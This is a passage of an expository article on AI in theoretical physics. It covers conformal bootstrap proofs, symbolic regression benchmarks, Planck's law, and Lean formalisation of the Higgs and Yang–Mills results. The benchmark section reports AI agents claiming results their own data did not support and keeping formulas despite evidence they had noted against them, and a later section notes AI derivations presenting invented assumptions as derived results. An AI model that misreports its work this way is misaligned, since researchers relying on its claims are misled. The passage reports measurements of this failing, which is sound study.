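- The coefficients that link σ, ε and the stress tensor lie well inside a region that Chang and colleagues drew generously around earlier results.

The assumption about σ and ε has a physical meaning. Each spin-0 operator with a dimension below 3 corresponds to a quantity an experimenter has to adjust to reach the critical point. A magnet has two such quantities, the temperature and the external magnetic field.

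### What this tells us about a real magnet

The bounds apply to any theory that meets the assumptions, but applying them to a material takes further steps. Reehorst (2026), in *Region bounds, error margins and certified positivity in the numerical conformal bootstrap*, points out that even the conformal symmetry of the critical Ising model is, strictly speaking, a conjecture, though theory and precise numerical tests support it. Nobody has proved that only one theory satisfies the assumptions either, but physicists believe it because of universality, the principle that microscopic details stop mattering near a critical point. Water at its critical point and magnets whose atoms can point only up or down should then have the same exponents as the Ising model.

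If all this is right, the exponent ν determines how quickly aligned patches grow near the critical temperature T_c, whatever the magnet is made of. Their typical size is proportional to |T − T_c|^(−ν), so moving halfway to T_c makes them about 1.55 times larger. Patches of higher and lower density in a fluid grow by the same factor. The bootstrap can't predict T_c itself, because T_c depends on the atoms and the forces between them.

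So a laboratory measurement mostly tests whether the theory applies to the material. If someone measured a ν of 0.70 in a magnet, physicists would suspect the measurement, or conclude that the magnet belongs to a different class, long before they doubted the bootstrap calculation.

### Turning a numerical bound into a proof

Reehorst identifies four gaps between a typical published bootstrap bound and a theorem, although the logic is that of a proof and physicists often call these bounds rigorous. Researchers test separate points and guess what happens between them. They check operators only up to some maximum spin, although the crossing equation contains operators of every spin. They approximate the functions F, and they use computer arithmetic that rounds. In the toy example, −2 + Δ is a straight line, so checking it at Δ = 2 is enough. A real functional produces a complicated curve for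 every spin, and it is invalid if any of those curves dips below zero.

Gaps like these have caused errors. An earlier, widely used Ising island was slightly too small because the researchers had not mapped its shape finely enough. Reehorst also ran a test with three unknown dimensions. The usual point-by-point search took eight and a half hours and put the island's right-hand edge at about Δ_σ = 0.5255, although the equations allowed values up to about 0.5333. A search that excluded whole regions at once found the correct edge in under an hour and a half.

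The software can also give wrong answers. Some researchers stop the standard program when an error falls below a chosen threshold, and *Guaranteed Slater Conditions for the Numerical Conformal Bootstrap*, also by Reehorst (2026), shows that this can label allowed points as excluded and excluded points as allowed.

Reehorst closed all four gaps for a simpler version of the Ising problem, with 15 multipliers in each functional. He found the functionals with ordinary numerical methods, then used separate programs to check in exact arithmetic that they were nonnegative wherever required. Forty functionals, each covering a rectangle of possible values, surround the Ising island. For Δ_σ between 0.505 and 0.5405, they prove that ν lies between 0.565 and 0.690, provided that the dictionary between dimensions and exponents holds.

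That range is about half a million times wider than the one in the table, partly because Reehorst used a much smaller set of equations. The theorem also needs a stronger assumption, that the second spin-2 operator has a dimension of at least 5.5. One estimate of that dimension in the Ising model is 5.509 and another is 5.499 ± 0.017, so the assumption could be slightly false. Reehorst expects that a larger set of equations would make the assumption unnecessary.

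Checking all forty functionals takes about a thousand hours on a single processor core, or about 25 hours each. In a timing test at the same order, the search for a functional took about four minutes for each region it excluded. A full proof can therefore take much longer than the discovery, even when the check is purely mechanical.

### Allowed points

Exclusion is a proof, at least once someone has closed those gaps. An allowed point has only passed a necessary test.

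Suppose the toy problem had a third equation, so that v₀ = (1, −1, −2) and v(Δ) = (−1, Δ, Δ²). The single term with Δ = 1 solves the first two equations but fails the third, because 1 − 2 is not zero. Two terms with Δ = 0 and Δ = 2, each with p = ½, solve all three. A fourth equation might rule out that solution too.

The real problem works the same way. With 15 equations, any allowed point has a solution with at most 15 operators, whereas an actual theory has infinitely many. Reehorst's programs found such solutions in seconds when they could start from a nearby one. Each solution shows that no functional of that order can exclude the point, but not that a theory exists there.

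Striking features in bootstrap plots sometimes don't correspond to any real theory. An earlier study of the stress tensor alone had found a corner that matched no known theory. When Chang and colleagues used more derivatives, the bound tightened and excluded the corner, so they concluded that it was probably a numerical artefact. Another feature in their plots remains unexplained. They also note that the bounds from a fixed set of correlations usually converge close to a real theory without reaching it. To get closer, physicists have to add correlations of other operators.

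### AI searches

Most AI work on the bootstrap searches for solutions, which doesn't produce proofs. *Solving Conformal Field Theories with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) introduced reinforcement learning to the field. In a longer paper, *Conformal Bootstrap with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Kántor, Niarchos and Papageorgakis searched for up to 36 unknown dimensions and coefficients at once. They worked with well-known two-dimensional theories so they could compare the results with known answers.

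*Descending into the Modular Bootstrap* (Benjamin, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) searches for two-dimensional theories with a central charge c between 1 and 8/7, where no theory is known. When such a theory is placed on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, the result must not depend on which way round the torus one calls time. An optimiser adjusted lists of operators and found several candidates that meet this condition about as well as known theories do.

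The candidates may not be real theories. They satisfy only one of the necessary conditions, and only approximately, because the lists leave out operators of high dimension. Benjamin and colleagues found signs that some candidates would disappear if the lists were longer. They had to estimate how much error the missing operators cause, because otherwise the optimiser found unstable and unphysical solutions. They say discussions with Claude Opus 4.1 led to their method.

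A known bound limits the smallest dimension to at most c/6 + 1/3, which is 0.5 at c = 1. For c between 1.00 and 1.06, the optimiser repeatedly failed to find good solutions with a smallest dimension between 0.3 and 0.5. This suggests that the true limit is lower, but a failed search doesn't prove that no solutions exist. In a talk about the work, Thaler (2026), one of the four physicists, called this an "apparent" obstruction. A functional that excludes such solutions would prove that the limit is lower.

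In *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues trained small neural networks to reconstruct whole correlation functions from the crossing equation, the dimensions of two operators and the function's value at one point. Infinitely many functions fit that information, but after minutes of training on a laptop, the networks came within a few percent of the right one in many theories, including the three-dimensional Ising model. This is probably because neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first, and physical correlation functions seem to be unusually smooth. Nobody has proved that they always are, so in a new theory the answer would need an independent check.

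Language models have also worked as research assistants. For *The Free Scalar as a Thermal Envelope for Three-Dimensional CFTs* (2026), the physicist Herzog asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 for a question worth a short paper. Each proposed three, and the models ranked all six. The question that was kept, one of Claude's, led to a conjecture about three-dimensional conformal theories at nonzero temperature. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 then checked the examples and added a few but could not find a proof, so the conjecture rests on the cases that people and models thought to try. *BootLoops* (2026), a toolkit for AI agents, uses a different kind of bootstrap to find exact formulas for the integrals in Feynman diagrams. It combines knowledge of where an integral becomes singular with a fit to very precise numerical values.

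Reehorst thanks Claude and ChatGPT for help in all phases of the research. The exact check would reject a bad functional whatever its source, but readers still have to trust the checking programs, which the models may also have helped write. Reehorst reduced the risk of an error in those programs by having a second, independently written program repeat the central positivity test.

### Bounds on scattering

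The S-matrix bootstrap applies similar reasoning to particle collisions. The S-matrix is the collection of all a theory's scattering amplitudes. Physicists require that probabilities never exceed 1, that the amplitudes vary smoothly with energy, and that they satisfy a crossing equation, which relates collisions that differ by exchanging incoming particles for outgoing antiparticles. These conditions limit how strongly particles can interact.

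*The S-matrix bootstrap with neural optimizers I* (2024) bounded two numbers that describe how identical particles scatter at low energy in a simplified model. A neural network found the same allowed region as a standard method that constructs amplitudes, and the same limits as another that uses functionals. *Neural S-matrix bootstrap II* (2026) constructed amplitudes for collisions that create new particles, at energies up to a hundred million times the particle's mass.

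Constructing amplitudes shows what the conditions allow, but only the functional method can prove a limit. According to Reehorst, the existing proofs have much the same gaps as proofs in the conformal bootstrap. One study checked its functionals up to a maximum spin and found small violations at higher spins.

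## Formulas fitted to data

Symbolic regression starts from a table of measurements, unlike the bootstrap, which starts from general principles and needs no measurements. A computer searches for a short formula that reproduces the table. Checking a formula against the table takes a fraction of a second, but a good fit shows only that the formula works for those measurements.

A program that fits formulas to data may be looking for a law that the grader knows but the program doesn't, a famous law that a language model may have memorised, or a law that nobody knows. All three tasks produce a formula that fits some data, but only the first two have a known answer to check it against. So even if a system is good at rediscovering known laws, physicists may have no easy way to check a new law it proposes.

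### How the search works

Programs usually store a formula as a tree. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r². The variables and numbers (G, m₁, m₂, r and 2) are at the ends of the branches, and the operations (two multiplications, a division and a power) are where the branches meet.

With five possible operations at each joint and five possible entries at each end, there are about 27 million trees with four joints and about 10¹⁵ with eight. Many of these are the same formula written differently, but trying them all soon becomes impossible. Most programs instead start with random trees, keep the ones that fit the data best, and change or swap their branches to make new ones.

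For each tree, the program adjusts the constants to best fit the data and records the remaining error. Longer formulas nearly always fit better. With enough constants, a formula can pass through every point and reproduce the measurement errors along with the physics. The program therefore adds a penalty for length, or lists the best formula of each length and lets the user pick the point where extra length stops reducing the error much. Either way, someone has to decide how much an extra term must reduce the error to justify including it.

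Units can cut the search down enormously. Suppose the force between two bodies depends only on G, m₁, m₂ and r. The combination Gm₁²/r² has the units of a force, and the ratio m₂/m₁ has no units, so the formula must be

F = (Gm₁²/r²) × f(m₂/m₁)

The search over four variables is now a search for one function of one variable. Symmetry narrows it further, because swapping the bodies must leave the strength of the force unchanged. That allows f(u) = u, which gives Newton's law, but also f(u) = 1 + u², which makes the force proportional to m₁² + m₂². One more measurement distinguishes the two, because if the masses start equal, doubling one doubles the force under Newton's law but multiplies it by 2.5 under the alternative.

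This shortcut relies on the units of G, which physicists know only because they already have the law. Someone who didn't know those units could not have derived the 1/r² from units alone.

### Rediscovering famous laws

In 2020 Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark released AI Feynman, a program that finds formulas that fit data. It first uses the variables' units to simplify the problem, then trains a neural network to fit the data and uses the network to look for symmetries and ways to split the problem into smaller ones. They tested the program on 100 equations from *The Feynman Lectures on Physics*, using data generated from the equations themselves. It recovered all 100, while the best earlier software recovered 71. On a harder set of 20, it raised the success rate from 15 to 90 percent.

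Pablo Lemos and colleagues later trained a neural network on 30 years of positions of the Sun, the planets and their large moons to predict their motions. They then used symbolic regression to turn the force it had learned into a formula. The result was equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation, and the method also worked out the masses. However, they had built in Newton's second and third laws of motion and the assumption that physics is the same in every place and direction, so only the force law and the masses were left to find.

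A more recent system, AI-Newton, starts without any built-in physics. It takes data from a collection of experiments, defines its own concepts, and has arrived at Newton's second law, the law of gravitation and conservation laws.

The researchers in all these projects knew what the answer should look like. If the program is a language model, it may have memorized the answer. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, found signs of this when they ran a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the Feynman equations. Its error dropped suddenly within the first few attempts, as if the model were using the variable names to reproduce a memorized formula. In a real search, the error would have fallen gradually.

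LLM-SRBench makes it harder for models to recite known equations. In 111 of its problems, a familiar equation is solved for a different variable, and another 128 combine standard terms with invented ones. The best systems solved 31.5 percent of the rearranged problems and 28.1 percent of those with invented terms. These scores are now mostly of historical interest, because the models tested were no newer than GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini also got about 7 percent of the rearranged equations right without seeing any data.

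In 2025 Cornelio and colleagues gave GPT-5 data on pairs of stars that obey Kepler's third law, but hid what the variables meant by calling the separation x, the masses y and z, and the period u. GPT-5 tried several kinds of formula and missed the right one, u = √(x³/(y + z)), which it would surely have recognised with the usual labels.

Another way to measure memorisation is to ask a model for the formula before showing it any data. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 118 published formulas from six sciences, giving each model only a description of the inputs and the output. All fourteen models could produce the same 11 formulas, and no model could produce any of another 46. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most, at 44 percent. *PhysGym*, a set of simulated physics experiments, lets researchers vary how much background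 information an agent receives, which also helps to separate memory from inference.

### Laws changed for the test

NewtonBench alters 12 familiar laws of physics so that a model can't recite the answer from memory. For instance, gravity might weaken as 1/r^1.5 instead of 1/r², with the units of the constant changed to match. Zheng and colleagues made 108 altered laws and placed each in three settings, for 324 tasks. In the simplest setting, the model chooses the inputs and sees the law's output. In the other two, the law is one part of a larger system, such as an orbiting body, and the model must infer the law from the system's behaviour.

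In 2025 GPT-5 recovered 75.9 percent of the laws overall and 40.3 percent of the most heavily altered laws in the most complex systems. Even a little noise in the simulated measurements sharply lowered the models' scores.

This is still hard for lighter models. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three of them in a simple agent loop, with and without software that records every hypothesis and the evidence for and against it. (This Yu is not the author of DualityCert.) The software raised Gemini-3.7-Flash's score on NewtonBench from 37.7 to 53.0 percent, and Muse-Glimmer-30B's from 66.5 to 72.1 percent. These are not frontier models, so the scores don't show what the best current systems can do.

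In 25 percent of its runs with the simple loop, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite made claims that its own data did not support. In 16 percent, it noted evidence against its formula but kept the formula anyway. The record reduced these figures to 20 and 9.5 percent. The agent could have checked its formula against the data in moments, so the difficulty in these runs was acting on the check.

Better predictions did not always come with better explanations either. In another benchmark, DiscoverPhysics, agents watch particles move in a world with unfamiliar physics, then submit a law and explain it in words. The record cut Gemini-3.7-Flash's error in predicting motion tenfold, but its explanation score fell from 0.539 to 0.506.

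Huang and colleagues also hid altered laws, each a new variant of a published formula, with noise modelled on the real data. GPT-6 recovered the complete law in 42 percent of cases. Remembering the published formula helped models find only the familiar part of the altered law. On average, the models found the published form 92 percent of the time when all of them could recite it and 61 percent when none could, but they recovered the complete altered law about 12 or 13 percent of the time in both groups. For the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a substance absorbs light, all fourteen models found the textbook formula, but none found the complete altered one.

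Other tests change the physics of a whole simulated world. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) describes a room with three movable balls. One version of the room follows ordinary physics, and each of fourteen others changes a single law. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in worlds whose physics contradicts their training. They passed 6 of 15 trials in a world where force equals mass times velocity, 6 of 15 under Aristotle's mechanics, and none of 15 in a world with changes to four areas of physics.

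Even on NewtonBench, grading depends on judgment, because a language model decides whether an answer is equivalent to the hidden law. Some benchmarks of physics calculations also use a language model to judge equivalence.

### Wien's law and Planck's law

A hot oven with a small hole in it gives off radiation whose spectrum depends only on the oven's temperature. In 1896 Wilhelm Wien proposed a formula for this spectrum, and in October 1900 Max Planck proposed a slightly different one. Apart from a constant factor that is the same in both, they are

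Wien: ν³ / e^x

Planck: ν³ / (e^x − 1)

where x = hν/kT. Here ν is the frequency of the radiation, T is the temperature, and h and k are constants of nature. Planck's formula gives more radiation than Wien's by a factor of 1/(1 − e^(−x)):

| hν/kT | Wavelength at 1,500 K (micrometres) | Planck's value divided by Wien's |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.007 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 96 | 10.5 |

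Someone with measurements only at x = 5 and above, accurate to one percent, could not tell Wien's formula from Planck's. A symbolic regression program would return Wien's, because both fit and Wien's is shorter by a minus sign and a 1. Even though the program worked correctly, its formula would be wrong by a factor of ten at x = 0.1.

Taking more measurements in the same range would help only if they were much more precise. It was easier to measure outside that range. In 1900 physicists in Berlin measured much longer wavelengths and found that Wien's formula failed there. At x = 0.1, for example, doubling the temperature roughly doubles the radiation according to Planck's formula, but raises it by only 5 percent according to Wien's. Whole theories can also agree on all the existing data and differ elsewhere, though the measurement that separates them may be much harder to take.

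Planck found his formula before he had a reason for it. He spent the next two months looking for one, and the derivation he presented in December 1900, which began quantum theory, required energy to come in packets of size hν.

### New formulas for real data

When there is no reference answer, researchers usually hold out part of the data, fit the formula to the rest, and check how well it predicts the held-out part. This is a much better test than the original fit, especially if the held-out data cover a different range.

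The best-known new formula from symbolic regression concerns dark matter, the unseen material that makes up most of the matter in the universe. In 2020 Miles Cranmer, Kyle Cranmer and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the density of a clump of dark matter from the clumps around it, then extracted a formula from the network. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, the formula fitted the data better than one made by people. It also made better predictions than the network on data unlike the training set.

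Those data came from a detailed computer simulation, so the test shows that the formula summarises the simulation well. Whether it also describes the real universe depends on how accurate the simulation is. Kyle Cranmer told Quanta Magazine that the equation describes the data very well but is "lacking the story about how you get there".

Huang and colleagues tested this kind of discovery on a larger scale, using 118 problems based on real measurements or the output of scientific simulations. For each problem, they asked models for a formula that predicts the reserved data better than the best published one. GPT-6 succeeded on 59 percent of the problems whose published formula no model could recite, and on 36 percent of those whose formula every model could recite. Models may search less for a better formula when they remember a good one, or the famous formulas may be harder to beat.

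One problem, which repeats the trouble with Wien's law, concerns how electric charge is distributed inside the proton. Physicists measure this by scattering electrons off protons. The models received 37 measurements at values of Q² (a measure of how hard the electron hits) up to 1.83, and the test used values from 2.07 to 5.85. GPT-5.4-mini tried several formulas that all fit those 37 measurements with typical errors of about 0.012, but their predictions at Q² = 5.85 ranged from 0.088 to 1.02.

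It submitted a formula that levels off smoothly, with an error on the reserved data about 13 percent larger than that of the published formula. This was the third-best result among the fourteen models. Eight models scored zero, meaning their error was at least twice that of the published formula, though seven of them had met every scientific requirement on the grader's list.

Only the grader can see the reserved data, so an agent has to choose its final answer without them, and it often chooses badly. When GPT-5.4-mini chose among five of its own formulas, it passed over a better one 60 percent of the time, meaning one that was at least as good on both fit and scientific validity and better on one of them. Across all the models, the better-fitting formula was also the more scientifically valid one only about 54 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The best-fitting formula for how gold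 absorbs neutrons, from Qwen3.7-Max, contained a peak near 47 electronvolts that is not in the data.

### Checking a formula against theory

Cornelio and colleagues propose to filter out such formulas by testing whether they follow from accepted physics. To explain why data may not be enough in general, they cite a proof by Shumaylov and colleagues that data alone can determine a system's law only if the system is chaotic. For instance, a planet in a circular orbit stays at the same distance from its star, so no one can learn from its motion how gravity changes with distance.

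Their first system, AI-Descartes (2023), finds formulas that fit the data and then passes them to a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from axioms. It ranks the formulas by their error on the data and by how far their predictions are from those of a formula that follows from the axioms. It was tested on Kepler's third law, the slowing of moving clocks in relativity, and a law describing how gases stick to surfaces. With few data points, several formulas fitted about equally well, and the axioms helped to choose between them.

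AI-Hilbert (2024) uses the axioms during the search itself, and can return a certificate along with the formula. A simple case shows how this works. For a light planet in a circular orbit of radius r around a star of mass M, Newton's laws give v²r = GM, where v is the planet's speed. The planet also covers the circumference once per period p, so vp = 2πr. Kepler's third law for this orbit is GMp² = 4π²r³, and the certificate is

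GMp² − 4π²r³ = −p² × (v²r − GM) + r(vp + 2πr) × (vp − 2πr)

The axioms make v²r − GM and vp − 2πr zero, so the left side is zero too. A computer has to search for the multipliers, −p² and r(vp + 2πr), but anyone can check them by multiplying out the brackets. The speed v cancels out, so astronomers don't have to measure it.

This is a much stronger check than a good fit, but it covers a narrow range of problems. AI-Hilbert handles only polynomials and ratios of polynomials, so it could not produce Planck's formula, which contains an exponential. AI-Descartes accepts other kinds of formula, but it uses the theory only after the search ends. For a full check, both need someone to write out every relevant axiom in a form a computer can use. Theorem provers are often slow and may never reach an answer on some questions.

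The background theory can also be wrong. Classical physics, the accepted theory in 1900, implies that the radiation from the oven is proportional to ν²T. This prediction is within about 5 percent of Planck's formula at x = 0.1, but about 29 times too large at x = 5. A check against classical physics would have rejected Planck's formula, even though it fitted the measurements. AI-Descartes can compare several sets of axioms and pick the one that best fits the data, but this would not have helped in 1900, because nobody had yet written down the axioms of quantum theory.

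### Is fitting the right model?

Some physicists think that the deepest theories don't come from fitting formulas to data, however well the fit is checked. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) divide the history of physics roughly into three stages: predicting patterns, finding formulas that fit, and building theories from principles. They put Kepler's laws and Planck's early formula in the middle stage. They argue that AI has been moving backwards through these stages. Its early successes in physics were explicit formulas, while the most prominent recent ones, such as weather prediction with neural networks, are accurate but contain no readable formula.

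Shalyt and colleagues' main example is general relativity. Einstein started from principles, such as the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, rather than fitting a formula to Mercury's orbit. He looked for a theory that satisfied those principles and then compared it with observations. As of July 2026, Shalyt and colleagues knew of no AI discovery in physics that rested on a new principle or a new mathematical framework. They think new ideas are easy to generate, but it is hard to judge which of them are worth years of work.

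Planck's case suggests that the line between fitting and theory is less sharp than this. Planck found the formula first, and his attempt to explain it produced a new principle. A system that reliably found such formulas would give theorists something definite to explain, even if it could not explain them itself. Shalyt and colleagues acknowledge that the history is untidy. Maxwell, for example, reached his equations of electromagnetism using a mechanical model that he later abandoned. They also accept that some subjects, including the behaviour of electrons in solids, may have no simple law.

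Shalyt and colleagues favour tests in which a system has to invent principles, including one suggested by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. A model would train only on what physicists knew by 1911, and researchers would see whether it arrived at general relativity. The model would still be rediscovering a known theory, but it could not have memorised it. If AI systems passed such tests and still produced no comparable new theory, Shalyt and colleagues would take that as a sign that the remaining theories are too complex to find or too hard to test.

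## Machine-checked proof in physics

Like AI-Hilbert, Lean can certify that a result follows from its axioms, but it can do so for almost any kind of mathematics. People or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs as Lean code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the code.

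The kernel could have a bug. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, mentions one that affected Lean's soundness, its ability to reject false proofs. But the kernel is only a few thousand lines long, and a presentation by the Lean project (2026) lists several independent versions, written in C++, Rust and Lean itself. Anyone with doubts can check a proof with more than one of them. Checking whether the code means what its author intended is usually harder.

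### Proofs and definitions

Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, give a small example. They define a particle as a mass, a velocity and a proof that the mass is positive, and its kinetic energy as ½mv². Lean accepts a three-line proof that the kinetic energy is never negative.

Lean would accept the same theorem if someone had defined kinetic energy as mv² by mistake, because that is never negative either. It would also accept the theorem for a particle moving at nearly the speed of light, where ½mv² is the wrong formula. So even after Lean has checked a proof, someone has to judge whether the formal statement expresses the intended physics and whether its assumptions suit the system under study. Checking the assumptions may take an experiment.

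Mathematicians have to check definitions too. Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. The Xena post gives a two-line version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who knows Lean can spot the error quickly. But a recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions, and a mistake in any of them could change what the statement means.

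Sometimes the code proves a different theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, in about 38 of those with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

In *New Member*, a message to other Lean users, Washburn (2025) announced a 9,250-line proof that Yang–Mills theory, the theory behind the nuclear forces, exists. The proof had no added axioms and no "sorry", the word Lean users write in place of a missing proof. But it started from Recognition Science, a framework Washburn had developed. Its final theorem states that something satisfies a condition named "is_pure_su3_ym". The theorem's value depends on whether the code defines this condition as other physicists would, which Lean's kernel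 can't check.

### An error in a Higgs calculation

Joseph Tooby-Smith began a Lean library for high-energy physics called HepLean. It grew into PhysLean, which covers other parts of physics, and then merged with a library for quantum information to become Physlib. The aim is to do for physics what Mathlib, Lean's main library, does for mathematics. In September 2026 Mathlib contained 289,120 theorems from 772 contributors, so people who use it rarely have to start from nothing.

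Tooby-Smith found an error in a widely cited 2006 paper while formalising it. The paper is about the two-Higgs-doublet model, which adds a second Higgs field to the Standard Model. The potential of the two fields is a formula for the energy they store at each strength. It must have a lowest value, because otherwise the fields could release energy without limit and empty space would be unstable. The paper gave a condition meant to guarantee this, but Krippendorf and colleagues report that the condition missed edge cases and was insufficient in a marginal case.

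A simplified potential shows how such a condition can fail. Let K be the squared size of the fields, and let t describe the mixture of the two. For each mixture, the potential has the form

V = J₂K + J₄K²

where J₂ and J₄ depend on t. If J₄ is positive, the K² term eventually wins and V rises. If J₄ is zero, V still has a lowest value as long as J₂ is not negative. It is tempting to check each mixture this way and stop there.

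Suppose J₂ = −t and J₄ = t⁴, for t between 0 and 1. Every mixture passes, but the lowest value of V for a given t is −1/(4t²), which is −25 at t = 0.1 and −2,500 at t = 0.01. It falls without limit as t approaches zero, so the potential as a whole has no lowest value.

A person can easily assume that because every mixture has a lowest value, the potential has one too. In Lean the author has to prove that step, and here it is false. The paper had been in use for about twenty years, though the error should rarely affect practical work because it arises only when J₄ reaches exactly zero.

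Formalisation has also helped in quantum information theory. Researchers had found a gap in the original proof of the generalised quantum Stein's lemma. A Lean formalisation then checked a corrected proof and revealed several smaller imprecisions.

### Seiberg–Witten theory

The Higgs potential was a good candidate for Lean because physicists agree on its formula and the question about it is purely mathematical. But most results in theoretical physics have no rigorous proof to formalise. In *Axioms for physical reasoning* (2026), Michael Douglas, a physicist at Harvard, proposes a way to handle these results. He states the unproved physics as a short list of postulates and has Lean check everything that follows from them.

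Douglas's example is a 1994 result by Nathan Seiberg and Edward Witten, who worked out the exact low-energy behaviour of a theory that resembles the theory of gluons but has extra supersymmetry. Physicists trust the result completely, though nobody can prove it.

The theory has a continuous family of possible ground states, labelled by a complex number u. In most of them, the low-energy physics resembles electromagnetism, with a strength that depends on u. Seiberg and Witten found that this strength is encoded in the shape of a doughnut-like surface,

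y² = (x² − u)² − Λ⁴

where Λ is a fixed energy scale. The right-hand side is zero at four values of x, namely ±√(u + Λ²) and ±√(u − Λ²). When u is Λ² or −Λ², two of the four coincide and the surface pinches. In the physical theory, a charged particle becomes massless at those points.

Douglas keeps what Lean proves apart from what he assumes. The assumptions include eight physical postulates and some classical mathematics that nobody has yet formalised. These are the main entries in simplified form, as two separate lists:

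| Proved | Assumed |
|---|---|
| The equation describes a doughnut | Supersymmetry determines which particles remain at low energy |
| A quantity that must be positive to avoid negative probabilities is positive | The low-energy description fails only where a charged particle becomes massless |
| Explicit formulas for the two quantities that determine particle masses | Exchanging electric and magnetic charges in certain ways leaves the physics unchanged |
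| How the doughnut's shape changes when u is large | At weak coupling, all corrections beyond one loop come from instantons, a special kind of field configuration |
| Given the assumptions, a solution exists and is unique up to a relabelling of charges | Jacobi inversion, a classical theorem about functions on a doughnut |

The strength of the force illustrates this separation. Lean proves a purely mathematical statement about τ, the number that describes the doughnut's shape: when u is large, u dτ/du approaches i/π. A separate file, which Douglas calls a dictionary, defines the strength of the force to be τ. Since τ depends only on u/Λ², the chain rule gives Λ dτ/dΛ = −2u dτ/du, which approaches −2i/π. Physicists get the same value from an ordinary one-loop calculation. Anyone who doubts that the result describes the force has to question the definition, because the mathematics is proved.

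Readers can see all the assumptions without reading the proof. The postulates appear as conditions in the statement of each theorem, and the Lean command "#print axioms" lists the mathematical axioms the theorem depends on. Douglas thinks this is especially useful for AI-generated derivations, where he says the typical error is an invented assumption presented as a derived result. In Lean, the model would have to either prove the assumption or declare it.

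A declared assumption can still be wrong. If two postulates contradict each other, any statement can be proved from them, and the contradiction may be hard to find. A postulate can also be empty, and Lean would still accept it. Douglas notes that the postulate about weak coupling would rule nothing out unless it also specified how the instanton corrections scale.

Douglas checked the postulates using outside reviewers and a separate numerical calculation. Older evidence also supports them. After Seiberg and Witten proposed their solution, Nikita Nekrasov computed the instanton corrections directly, and mathematicians have proved that the sum agrees with the solution. This agreement is strong evidence because Nekrasov's method starts from a different physical assumption, also unproved, that adding up the instantons gives the exact answer.

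Douglas's method leaves a short, definite list of things to trust, including the postulates, the dictionary and the unformalised mathematics. Physicists have to judge the first two by the usual means. Douglas has finished only the simplest case. The version with more colours currently relies on one large mathematical axiom he has not yet proved.

### What it means for Yang–Mills theory to exist

Proving the Seiberg–Witten solution from first principles would require constructing the quantum theory it describes. Nobody had constructed any theory of this type in four dimensions. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had constructed several, including Yang–Mills theory.

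Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills published the theory in 1954. It generalises electromagnetism, but it had an obvious problem because it seemed to predict a massless charged particle that nobody had seen. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), a Chinese column on the announcement, recounts that Wolfgang Pauli had found something similar earlier and chose not to publish. Yang recalled in 2019 that he and Mills went ahead partly because the theory was so beautiful.

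Theories of this type now describe all the forces in the Standard Model. The version for the strong force, quantum chromodynamics, has passed many tests at particle colliders. It also accounts for most of the mass of ordinary matter. *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами* (Antipov, 2026) explains that the quarks in a human body have very little mass of their own, and nearly all the rest of the body's mass comes from the energy of their motion and interactions.

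So physicists could calculate with Yang–Mills theory and had no practical doubts about it, but they could not define it exactly. In principle, a prediction is an average over every possible arrangement of the fields throughout spacetime. It is unclear what this average means, because spacetime has infinitely many points. Physicists usually replace spacetime with a grid of points a distance a apart, do the calculation, and repeat it with finer grids.

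For the theory to exist in the mathematical sense, the results must settle down to a limit as a shrinks to zero. The limit must also satisfy a list of axioms. For example, rotating everything must change nothing, and no probability may be negative. The limit is hard to control because the strength of the force, g, has to change with the grid. For the gluons of the strong force on a fine grid, to a first approximation,

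g² = 8π² / (11 ln(1/aΛ))

where Λ is again a fixed energy scale. As a shrinks, g² falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. Going from aΛ = 0.01 to a grid a million times finer reduces it only to a quarter.

Earlier results covered easier cases. Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) proved in Lean that a free field, whose particles never interact, satisfies the standard axioms. Their first version assumed some known theorems, which later releases proved or avoided. Douglas's *lgt* library, listed on the Lean package index Reservoir, deals with gluons on a grid. By May 2026 it contained a full proof that when the force is strong there is a mass gap, a minimum energy needed to create a particle. This proof does not cover the continuum limit, where the force on the grid is weak.

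The Columbia University mathematician Peter Woit thought such work was unlikely to lead to Yang–Mills theory. In *Formalization of QFT?*, he objected that the interacting examples of this approach were all in two or three dimensions, and that in four dimensions it had been shown to give only free fields. People had spent fifty years trying to extend the approach to Yang–Mills theory, and Woit saw no sign of progress.

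The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists and has a mass gap. Although gluons have no mass in the equations, they should always clump together into massive particles called glueballs. Computer simulations strongly support this. OpenAI's result covers existence but not the mass gap, which is still an open problem.

### The review

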